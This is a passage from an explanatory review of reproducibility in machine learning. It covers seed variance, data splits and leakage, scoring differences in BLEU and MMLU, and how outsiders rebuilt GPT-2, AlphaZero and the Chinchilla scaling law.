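The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that scores roughly follow a bell curve, and that both methods have the same, known spread. But researchers have to estimate the spread from a few runs, and Colas and colleagues point out that small samples underestimate it on average. In one of their examples, a bad but plausible estimate from five runs would lead a researcher to plan for 7 runs when 17 are needed. They recommend using at least 20 runs to estimate the spread, and then doing more runs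 than the formula gives.

They also worked through a real comparison of two DDPG variants, which averaged 3,523 and 4,905 over five runs each. If the true difference was as large as it looked, five runs per variant had a 51% chance of missing it, and ten had a 19% chance. The formula above gives 12 runs rather than ten because they used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction and needs fewer runs. With ten new runs of each variant, the difference was clear (p = 0.0037).

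A replicator is in a worse position, because the number of original runs is already fixed. If the authors ran their method n₁ times and the replicator runs it n₂ times, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of s√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). When a paper reports a single run, this stays above s however many runs the replicator adds, so the replicator can reliably detect only a shortfall of at least about 2.8s. With five original runs, the limit is about 1.25s.

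### Scores from a handful of runs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that three to ten runs were usual in deep reinforcement learning. More runs can require a great deal of computing, since five runs on each of about 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" reports 100 training runs for each of five published algorithms on Atari 100k, a less compute-intensive test with 26 games and only two to three hours of play per game. It then draws small sets of these runs to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported. The usual summary, the median score across games, varied so much that some published values were far from what the same algorithm would typically get. The algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although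 the published scores suggest the opposite.

Agarwal and colleagues put the number of runs needed for medians on this test at 50 to 100, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. They recommend reporting a range of plausible values and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The interquartile mean needs far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.

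The number of runs needed depends on the task and the statistic. In a simple navigation task in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for a good estimate of the average.

### A repeatable result with an unreliable conclusion

Fixing the seed can make this problem harder to see. In *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) trained ten image classifiers on six datasets, with ten seeds for each combination. They then repeatedly picked one run of each classifier at random and ranked the classifiers on those runs, as if each had been trained only once.

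On MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits, the ranking changed greatly from one draw to the next. If an author had trained each classifier once and published the seeds, anyone with the code could have repeated the experiment, but the claim about which classifier was best would probably still have failed with other seeds. The ranking was more stable on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs. Some conclusions held on every dataset, such as the larger of two VGG networks beating the smaller. The classifiers' scores overlapped about as much even when the team carefully tuned each one separately.

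Bouthillier and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the data but kept the datasets fixed. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) later found that the choice of data was the largest source of variation, ahead of the starting weights. So if a program also uses its seed to split the data, a missing seed hides the split, which may matter more than the starting weights.

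### Language models

Large language models are less sensitive to the seed in some kinds of training than in others. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) repeatedly trained a small, 300-million-parameter model from scratch. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, had a standard deviation of only about 0.008 between runs. Varying just the starting weights or just the order of the data produced nearly the same spread as varying both, so reporting the seed for only one of them removes almost none of the variation. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which pretraining was also mostly stable, with a few outlying runs, while fine-tuning the older model BERT could give quite different results from one seed to another.

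In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model of about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, and found that changing only the seed could move its score more than any effect of data or training method they had measured. Three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They had already interpreted several differences between versions before running this test, and they withdrew five conclusions because of it. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per version at 90% power, and that a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. These run counts are uncertain, because the standard deviation of 4.4 points comes from only three runs and could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7.

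In the weak run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. But all three models reasoned in Greek, which was the purpose of the training. Someone replicating the paper with an unlucky seed would have missed the accuracy score by more than seven points and still confirmed the main result.

Benchmarks with few questions add more noise. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), three training runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model differed by 5 points on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest and by nearly 7 on the 2026 one. The run that scored lowest on the 2024 contest scored highest on the 2026 one. The runs' averages over four contests were only about 2 points apart.

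Even a single trained model can score differently from one run to the next, because it normally chooses its words partly at random. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models with 20 seeds each in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest variation on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 questions. The 15-point figure may be a range rather than a standard deviation, since independent answers to 30 questions would give a standard deviation of at most about 9 points, and no standard deviation in their main results exceeds that. One extra correct answer on the AIME adds 3.3 points, and they advise at least ten test runs on such small benchmarks. They also found differences of up to 8 points between computer clusters.

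When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models trained with reinforcement learning, most of those built on a popular small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 showed no meaningful improvement over it. DeepScaleR was the exception, scoring 37.0 against 28.7 on the 2024 AIME. The researchers tested one trained copy of each model, so their results do not show whether a new training run would do as well. The same limit applies to *LongR* (2026), whose trained model scored between 35.8 and 37.8 with three test seeds, well above the 31.8 of the version it was compared with.

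Other gains have persisted when the model was retrained with different seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a 3-billion-parameter model benefits from training on an artificial language before ordinary text. Across three training seeds, the average gains on the main tasks were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a grammar test, however, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a paper with one seed could have reported either a small harm or a benefit.

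### What the number and spread of runs add

If authors report how many runs they did and how much the scores varied, a replicator can judge whether a lower score is surprising and how many runs a fair comparison needs. A replicator can't judge either from the seed. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest that confidence intervals can replace documented seeds.

Replication also depends on whether the published score is an average or the best of several runs. Henderson and colleagues found that authors sometimes reported only their top runs. If a paper gives the best of ten runs without saying so, a replicator with a perfect copy of the method has a 1 in 11 chance of beating that score in a single run. A replicator who falls short could easily spend weeks looking for a missing detail of the method that doesn't exist.

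The results most likely to depend on a lucky seed are best-of-several scores, small improvements, rankings of similar methods, and scores on tests with few questions. Large effects are less likely to depend on the seed. For example, no plausible difference between seeds would close the wide gap in error rates between the 110-layer residual network and the ordinary network of the same depth.

Someone who only wants a working model can train it several times and keep the best one. If a method works in one run out of three, as one of Rahtz's configurations did, five independent runs have an 87% chance of at least one success. Withholding the seed would therefore hardly hinder them, unless each run is very expensive. Withholding the success rate might hinder them more, because a few early failures could persuade them that the method doesn't work.

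## How much can unstated data preparation and evaluation code change a result?

A replicator who does not know the original seed can train several times and average the scores. An unknown data split or scoring program is harder to work around, because a score based on other test data or other marking rules measures something slightly different. Mismatched datasets and undescribed splits were also the most consistent sign of failure in the 22 replication attempts by Gundersen and colleagues, though that study was too small to prove much.

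### What recommender papers left out

*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 conference papers from 2015 to 2018 that used deep learning to recommend items such as films, songs or articles. A paper counted as reproducible if it had working code and at least one of its datasets was available, with either the original train-test split or enough information to rebuild it. If these had not been published, Ferrari Dacrema and her colleagues wrote to the paper's researchers and waited 30 days. Seven of the 18 papers (39%) met the criteria.

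The other 11 did not qualify because the code was absent, broken or only a skeleton, or because the data was private. The team did not try to write the missing code from the papers' text. The 39% therefore measures how often authors supplied the materials for a rerun and is not comparable with Raff's 63.5%.

The team also compared the new methods from the seven papers that passed with much simpler ones, such as recommending items that resemble what the user chose before, and tuned the simple methods carefully. In six of the seven cases, simple methods often did better. For example, about 31% of the films in the top ten from a method called MCRec were correct, against 33% for a simple nearest-neighbour method. The seventh method clearly beat the simple ones but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

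The new methods ran, but the papers had compared them with poorly tuned older methods, so no missing detail explains these six results. Fuller papers could still have helped. Several did not explain how the older methods had been tuned, and a reader who knew how might have become suspicious without running anything.

The extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), covers 26 papers, of which 12 had a reproducible set-up. Simpler methods could outperform 11 of those 12. For three of the 12, the team could not reproduce the published numbers exactly. One was NeuRec, whose authors had released working code and detailed hyperparameters and also tried to help, but nobody could explain the difference.

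### Leads that depended on the test data

SpectralCF is one of the seven methods in the smaller study. Its authors described a random split, with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, and published the split they had used for MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. On that split, the method's recall was 50% higher than that of the best simple method. (Recall here is the share of a user's test items that appear among the first 20 recommendations.)

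Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues then made their own random splits as the paper described. On these splits, SpectralCF's recall was 18.4%, slightly below the 18.5% from recommending the most popular films to everyone and far below the 29.1% of the best simple method. Popular films dominated the published test set much more than they would a random one. The team asked the authors why and got no explanation.

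With only the description, outsiders would have got about 18% and probably looked for a mistake in their own programs. They could find the real cause because the file was published too.

Another method, DELF, did very well on a dataset of music purchases. The DELF paper split the data by date, and more than half of the items in the test set never appeared in training. DELF learns only from which users chose which items, so it could not have learned anything about these. It happened to put unfamiliar items near the top of its lists, which raised its score. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues left those items out, DELF's score fell below those of the simpler machine learning methods.

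### Data leakage

Data leakage means that information from the test data enters training, either directly or through the researchers' choices. Direct leakage occurs, for example, if a medical dataset has scans of the same patient in both the training and test sets. A network could then score higher on the test by recognising the patient instead of the disease.

The recommender studies found a less obvious misuse of test data. A network passes through its training data many times, and its accuracy goes up and down between passes, so researchers should use a separate validation set to decide when to stop. In at least six of the 12 papers with a reproducible set-up, the code used the test set to choose the stopping point or reported the best test scores from any point in training. Few of the papers mentioned a stopping rule, so a reader without the code could not have noticed this.

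Suppose a network's test accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and a paper reports the best of 20 checks. If the checks were independent, the reported accuracy would on average be about 0.9 points above the mean. In practice, successive checks give similar results, which makes the gain smaller, but it could still be larger than the lead over a rival method.

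This kind of leakage can therefore make a method look better than its rivals when it isn't, even though the original code reproduces the published number. It also misleads anyone replicating the work from the text, because they will score lower than the paper if they choose the stopping point properly. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues corrected the stopping rule and tuned the rival methods in the same experiments, so their comparison does not show how much of each published lead came from leakage.

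Outsiders often lack the materials to check how data preparation and evaluation code affected a result. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa, 2024) reviewed 56 papers on finding faults in software. Of these, 36 described their preprocessing, but only 24 shared the processed data. Code was accessible for 36 of the 56, and three quarters of those left out the code for the methods they compared against. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that such comparison methods were the main weakness in recommender research.

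### One translation, several scores

Evaluation code can change a published number even if the data and the model stay the same. The clearest example is BLEU, long the dominant automatic score for machine translation. It compares a program's output with a human reference translation:

BLEU = 100 · b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the translation that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and so on up to p₄, for runs of four words. The factor b lowers the score of translations that are too short.

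The scoring formula does not specify what counts as a word, so the same translation can get different scores. For example, if the output is "The rich-text format" and the reference is "The plain-text format", a program that splits text only at spaces matches two of three words and neither of the two pairs of adjacent words. A program that also splits at hyphens matches three of four words and one of three pairs, which gives a higher score.

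Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured this on real output. Each column below shows the scores for one set of translations from the same online system:

| Treatment of the text before scoring | German to English | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Common word-splitting script | 31.2 | 33.3 |
| The same, with compounds split | 31.7 | 33.3 |
| Official competition script | 33.0 | 32.0 |
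| Official script, ignoring capital letters | 34.2 | 32.8 |

The official script gives a higher score than the common one for German to English and a lower one for English to Russian, so a replicator who doesn't know which script a paper used can't correct for it by adding a constant. Differences between these common set-ups averaged about one point, more than many papers claimed as an improvement. The number of reference translations can matter even more. One English to Finnish system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two.

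Post also tried to determine how seven influential papers had computed their scores, and could not for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models. Even the name of a test set could be ambiguous, because two versions of a popular English–German set circulated, one with 2,737 sentences and the other with 3,004.

This gap is easy to close. Post released SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the references, processes them in a fixed way and prints a short line recording its settings. Not all researchers adopted it. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that researchers still often compared scores without knowing exactly how others had split the text. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2022) rescored open models from several earlier works and found differences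 of up to 1.7 points.

### Three ways to mark a multiple-choice test

A multiple-choice test seems to leave less room for this. MMLU, a widely used test of language models, has questions in 57 subjects with four possible answers each. In 2023 users noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored much lower on a public ranking than in its own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to three programs that all claimed to run the same test:

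- The original program looks at the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest as its answer.
- HELM, from Stanford, lets the model write its answer and checks whether it wrote the right letter.
- The Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the full text of the four answers.

Suppose the right answer is B, and the model gives B a higher probability than A, C or D, but gives the word "Zygote" a higher probability still. The original program marks the question as correct, while HELM, using the same prediction, marks it as wrong because the model would have written "Zygote".

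Over the whole test, the three programs gave these percentages:

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The Harness ranked Falcon above both LLaMA models, while the other two programs ranked it below both. The prompts also differed slightly, for example in whether the word "Choices" came before the answers, so the marking rule may not explain the whole gap. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that rankings on such tests are highly sensitive to very small details.

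Someone who had rebuilt the largest LLaMA model perfectly and tested it on MMLU with the Harness would have seen a score about 15 points below the published one and concluded that the training had failed. But the missing detail was easy to replace, because an outsider can try every public scoring program when only a few exist. In a forum thread, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one user pointed out that LLaMA's developers had not disclosed their prompts, and another reported getting close to the published score with HELM anyway.

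*Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) tested 25 models with one program and nearly identical prompts. For 18 of them, the result was within two points of the developer's figure, and the largest gap was five points. All eight models available only through a company's servers scored lower than their developers had reported, by about three points on average. The 17 with downloadable weights scored about half a point higher than reported, on average.

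Companies may have used more favourable prompts, but the gaps between their scores and outsiders' scores could also have innocent causes. OpenAI and Google had tested internal versions of some models that outsiders could not use. Claude 3 tended to answer in full sentences until Mai and Liang told it to give a single letter. Outsiders' scores also differ from one another. For Gemini Pro, Mai and Liang measured 70.0 and another group had measured 65.2, while Google reported 71.8.

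### Settings for reasoning models

Evaluating models that write out long chains of reasoning involves more choices. Hochlehnert and colleagues listed how developers had tested 21 such models on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest. Some developers let the model write up to 32,768 tokens, and others only about 3,000. Some ran the test once, while others averaged 64 attempts.

These settings change the answers themselves, so they can affect results more than the marking rule does. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, moved accuracy by up to 15 points. A low length limit cut models off before they finished. Models trained to follow instructions also did worse without their chat template, the standard markers around a user's message.

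The choice of testing software had less effect. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran two models with two programs under the same settings and describe the differences as generally one or two points. But while one model scored 26.6 with both programs, the other scored 22.2 with one and 17.7 with the other. With only three runs per score, much of that 4.5-point gap could be due to chance.

Unstated settings cause particular trouble when authors copy a competing model's score from another paper. If that model was tested at a worse temperature or with a shorter output limit, a new training method can appear to help when the gain comes only from the difference in test settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the best settings for each model separately before comparing the models.

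### Code that runs but gives no score

Releasing code does not always remove this uncertainty. Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, tried to get results from the code for eight papers, chosen at random from the 723 at a 2021 language-processing conference that linked to code. They spent a limited time on each paper, asked its authors for help when they got stuck, and got results for two of the eight.

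Only some of the six failures had to do with data or scoring:

- **Data preparation:** One program needed a file of word representations that was no longer online, and the preprocessing scripts were probably missing as well.
- **Evaluation:** One model trained as instructed, but the team could not score it because a package for computing ROUGE, a common measure for summaries, no longer worked.
- **Instructions:** Two releases did not explain which files or functions produced which result.
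- **Errors:** Two programs crashed. The authors of one later sent a fix, which the team had no time to test.

The summarisation paper counts as a failure even though the team had a trained model, which someone could have used to produce summaries or scored with another package. But the standard for success was low, since any results were enough. For one model in a paper counted as a success, the published score was 33.2 and the team got 5.8, perhaps because the model was trained on only 16 examples. Arvan and colleagues also did not try to rewrite any of the programs from scratch, so their 25% is little guide to how often independent reproduction would succeed.

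Results that depend on human judges, such as ratings of computer-written text, are even harder to repeat because they can vary with who the judges are, what instructions they get and which texts they see. The ReproHum project looked for experiments of this kind that other laboratories could repeat. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023) reports that only 13% of the papers it considered were both practical to repeat and had enough obtainable information. The team then found flaws in all but one of the experiments it had selected. As with the recommender papers, complete information would have helped others reject some of these results rather than confirm them.

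### The dispute over Google's breast-cancer model

In January 2020, McKinney and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their model had outperformed radiologists at finding breast cancer in X-rays. They did not release the code, which depended on Google's internal tools and hardware, but wrote that their description was detailed enough for others to rebuild the system with public software.

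Haibe-Kains and colleagues disagreed in *Transparency and Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence*, which *Nature* published that October. The system combined three networks, and the paper describing it left out basic settings for some of them, such as the learning rate, the optimiser or the length of training. It also left out the settings for the random changes the program made to the training images, a part of data preparation that can affect accuracy considerably.

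McKinney and colleagues replied with an addendum that supplied more of the training details. They also pointed out that researchers could apply for access to their largest dataset, which came from British screening centres. They still did not release the code.

Neither side reported trying to rebuild the model, so the exchange does not settle whether the original description was sufficient. Specialists can search for most of the missing settings. The scans are harder to replace, because nobody can check the published accuracy without the same test cases, however good their own model is.

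### When the method works but the number does not match

Evaluation code normally runs after training, so a replicator who lacks it can still have an equally good model. LLaMA, for example, was no worse at answering questions when the Harness gave it 48.8. Without the scoring rule, a replicator can't match the published number and sometimes can't compare methods fairly, but usually can still use the method.

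This is less true if the scoring program also supplies the rewards in reinforcement learning. If it rejects correct answers because of their format, the model learns from incorrect rewards. Some test settings also matter in ordinary use. A model run without its chat template, or with too low a token limit to finish its reasoning, will perform worse for users as well as in tests.

Data preparation is more likely than evaluation code to stop a method from working, because it determines what the model learns from. Rahtz lost about two months because one network received observations that had not been normalised. MCRec needs prepared chains of links between users and films. Its release includes these chains for MovieLens but not the code that constructs them, so Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues gave detailed results for only one of MCRec's three datasets. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based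 Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites an earlier study of text mining in which missing information about the datasets caused 80% of the failed reproductions.

Even so, it matters which part of the preparation is missing. Leaving out a step that the method depends on, such as rescaling the inputs, will cause problems on any dataset. Rules for cleaning one dataset matter little to someone who wants to use the method on their own data. Leaving out how the data was split into training and test sets mainly makes the claim harder to check, since an outsider can still train the method on a new split. SpectralCF, for example, ran on new splits but did no better than a list of popular films.

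A replicator who gets a lower score than the paper reports can narrow down the cause by running a public model with a known score through the same test. If that model also scores far below its published figure, the problem is probably in the scoring or the test data. If it scores as expected, the problem is more likely to be in the training program or the training data.

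## How quickly did outsiders rebuild results whose details were not released?

Most of the gaps described so far were accidents or ways of saving space. Laboratories have also announced major results while withholding the code, the data or the trained model, and outsiders have rebuilt several of these results. Some rebuilds took only a few months, though the outsiders often had a great deal of donated or company-owned computing power.

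### GPT-2: two rebuilds with different results

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared malicious uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the large model, the training code and the dataset, called WebText.

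OpenAI did not expect withholding the full GPT-2 model to prevent replication. It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then released larger versions in steps. The full model came out in November 2019, nine months after the announcement.

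Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a model of the same size by early June. He describes the work in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He had never used the transformer design or Google's TPU chips. The project took him about 200 hours, mostly in April and May. Google lent him the chips for free, and he spent €600 to €800 of his own money on other cloud services.

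The paper gave Leahy the size of the network and the general recipe for WebText, which was to collect the pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points. He had to guess much of the rest:

- how OpenAI changed the learning rate during training
- how it used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training
- how it cleaned the text of each page
- how it joined separate pages into training examples

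He also replaced the Adam optimiser with one called Adafactor because Adam needed more memory than his chips had.

Leahy at first believed he had replicated GPT-2, but his test program was faulty and he had let training and test data mix. OpenAI helped him measure the model properly, and he published the results in an *Addendum*. The scores below are perplexities, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

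| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy suspected that his model wrote worse text than even the smallest GPT-2, which had less than a tenth as many parameters. He blamed his training set-up and hyperparameters, since he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. He thought he had found the faults and could easily fix them, but he decided not to continue and never released the model.

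Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, came much closer. They published their model between August and November, while OpenAI was still withholding its largest one. *OpenGPT-2* estimates that training cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, though Google again supplied the computing. It reports perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets.

They also had to rebuild WebText without the cleaning rules. They tried several times to ask OpenAI's researchers about the model and its evaluation, without success. They removed duplicates, Wikipedia pages and any document shorter than 128 tokens. The sample of WebText that OpenAI later released contained documents as short as 40 tokens and none longer than 1,024, whereas their version had no upper limit. These differences evidently did little harm.

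The Brown students, Gokaslan and Cohen, had the important advantage of starting from working code. They adapted the code for Grover, a similar language model released by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, and kept most of its hyperparameters. Leahy had written his program from the paper. The two attempts differed in several ways, so they cannot prove which difference mattered, but they fit the pattern in reinforcement learning, where a complete working configuration for a related task was more useful than any single missing value. They also suggest that the training set-up was harder to replace than the dataset.

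OpenAI's partial releases also helped. Gokaslan and Cohen used the tokenizer that OpenAI had published with the small models, so they did not have to guess how to split text into tokens.

It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the missing details. OpenAI considered the progress of replications when deciding what to release next, so its nine-month schedule is not an independent measure of how long outsiders would have taken to rebuild the model. Also, a student without free chips could not have rebuilt it even with a complete description.

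The cost of the computing has since fallen sharply. By 2024, the programmer Andrej Karpathy had written a program that trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). The withheld model was about twelve times larger, so it would have cost considerably more to train. Karpathy's program also used a large public collection of web text, so people who follow his method don't have to rebuild WebText.

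### AlphaZero: a clear method and an enormous bill

DeepMind published papers on AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and on its simpler successor, AlphaZero, that December. Both learn Go by playing against themselves, without human games. The papers described the method, but DeepMind released neither the code nor the trained networks.

The method has two parts. A neural network looks at a position, estimates who will win and assigns a probability to each possible move. A search then uses the network to explore likely continuations, and the moves that the search prefers become the training targets for the next version of the network. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest value of

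Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, and n is the number of times it has tried the move. The constant c controls how strongly the search favors moves it has rarely tried. Neither paper gave the value of c.

The value of c can determine whether the search ever tries a move. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times without trying a move that the network gave a 5% probability. The second term then gives that move a bonus of 0.5 × c. Results range from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. With c = 5 the bonus is 2.5, more than the whole difference between losing and winning, so the search will try the move however good the others look. With c = 0.5 the bonus is 0.25, and the search may never try the move.

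A team at Facebook rebuilt the system as ELF OpenGo and released its code and a trained network on 2 May 2018, between six and seven months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, list which details the two papers gave:

| Detail | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search constant c | Not given | Not given | 1.5 |
| Virtual loss constant | Not given | Not given | 1.0 |
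| Recent games kept for training | 500,000 | Not given | 500,000 |
| Simulations per move in training | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Hardware for self-play | Not given | 5,000 TPUs | 2,000 GPUs |

Two missing constants did not delay Tian and colleagues for long. They chose c = 1.5 after some preliminary experiments, and in shortened training runs it clearly beat both 0.5 and 5. The virtual loss constant keeps parallel parts of the search from all exploring the same move by temporarily counting that move as a loss. They picked the most natural value, one loss, and it was about as good as any. Against this default, a program with the constant set to 0.5 won 49% of its games, compared with 22% at 0.1 and 32% at 2.

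The team had more trouble with the network's batch normalisation, which nobody had listed among the missing settings. Standard software maintains running averages for it, and these lagged behind the changing network and weakened its play. The team had to recalculate them after every 1,000 training batches. They also once mistakenly gave the move predictions far too little weight in training. The program still reached the level of a strong amateur before its progress nearly stopped, so the team could easily have mistaken this serious error for a limit of the method.

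An early version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, but the team had changed the code during its training and could not repeat their own result. They had to train another network from scratch. It overtook the early version after about ten days' worth of training on the cluster and eventually won 60% of games against it.

 The full run lasted 16 days.

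Computing power was the larger obstacle. Tian's slides, *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, list missing details as the first difficulty, but the second is that a single graphics processor would have needed 15.5 years just to play the training games for the smaller AlphaGo Zero network. Few organisations could run 2,000 processors for two weeks.

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a programmer who wrote chess and Go software mostly as a hobby, found another way to get the computing power: he asked volunteers to run self-play games on their home computers. His program, Leela Zero, closely follows the AlphaGo Zero paper, and recomputing DeepMind's network would take an estimated 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, according to its documentation. He recalls expecting about ten volunteers and getting more than 500, in a European Go Federation interview (*Gian-Carlo Pascutto*, 2018). By May 2018 Leela Zero was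 beating strong professionals, although an early version of ELF OpenGo won 980 of 998 games against it.

The missing search constant caused a much longer delay in chess. Volunteers adapted Leela Zero into Leela Chess Zero, and their progress report *Leela in December* (2019) calls the constant one of the crucial details missing from DeepMind's paper. The project judged the value in one long training run too low and raised it to 5 for another run, which never worked well and was suspended in November 2018. The delay was longer because the volunteers learned from full-length runs, whereas Tian and colleagues had found a good value with short experiments.

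DeepMind published a fuller AlphaZero paper with pseudocode in December 2018, a year after the first version. The Leela Chess Zero volunteers then compared it with their own program and listed the differences in *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018). For example, AlphaZero added randomness to its choice of moves only in the first 15 moves of each training game.

Later teams needed less computation. *Minigo* describes another reproduction, which matched Leela Zero after ten days on 800 of Google's TPUs. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced KataGo, which learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo, measured by network computation in self-play. Once outsiders had a working version, they could improve on it instead of guessing what DeepMind had done.

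### Scaling laws: data recovered from a figure

A scaling law predicts how well a language model will perform from its size and the amount of training text. Laboratories use such laws to decide how to spend a computing budget, since a larger model leaves less computing for text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published an influential law, known as Chinchilla after the model that they trained with it. One of their three methods fitted the formula

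L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

to the results of their training runs. L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, while E, A, B, α and β are constants to estimate. They did not publish the underlying data, but they plotted it.

Two years later, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), from the research institute Epoch AI, reconstructed the data from the plots and fitted the formula again. The published constants did not match the data or agree with DeepMind's other two methods. The published uncertainty ranges were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Since uncertainty normally shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the ranges were about 35 times too narrow.

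Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to two details. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because the error it was minimising was poorly scaled. The paper also printed rounded constants, while the text file used to typeset it contained more exact ones. Rounding matters because the exponents apply to very large numbers. If β is 0.285 and a paper prints 0.28, the last term of the formula is about 15% too large for a model trained on a trillion tokens.

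Nobody had to train a language model for this reanalysis, and its estimates agreed with those from DeepMind's other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed that the main advice holds when researchers vary the analysis. Publishing a detailed figure can therefore reveal much of the data that someone wants to withhold.

Outsiders also had to explain why Chinchilla contradicted an earlier law, which Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2020. OpenAI's law recommended spending much more of any extra computing on a larger model. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced OpenAI's law on two public datasets and then changed one choice after another until they arrived at DeepMind's. Three choices explained the conflict:

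- **Cost of the last layer:** whether the computing budget includes the step that turns the network's output into a probability for every possible token. This step takes up a large share of the work in small models.
- **Warmup:** how long the learning rate rises at the start of training. A warmup that suits a large model can take up too much of a small model's short training run.
- **Tuning:** whether researchers adjust the optimiser's settings separately for each model size.

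DeepMind had suggested a different cause, how the learning rate falls during training, but Porian and colleagues found that this was not essential. So even experts at a leading laboratory had misjudged which detail separated their result from a rival's.

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many leave out details needed to replicate their conclusions. A missing detail here can do more harm than slightly lowering a score, because a laboratory that follows the wrong scaling law may spend a large budget on a model of the wrong size.

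### Reasoning models: from o1 to DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI published test results and a general description but no training recipe. Within about six months, DeepSeek, xAI, Google, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot had all presented reasoning models. These companies are not typical outsiders, and some may have been working on the idea already, so their speed does not show how much anyone could infer from what OpenAI published.

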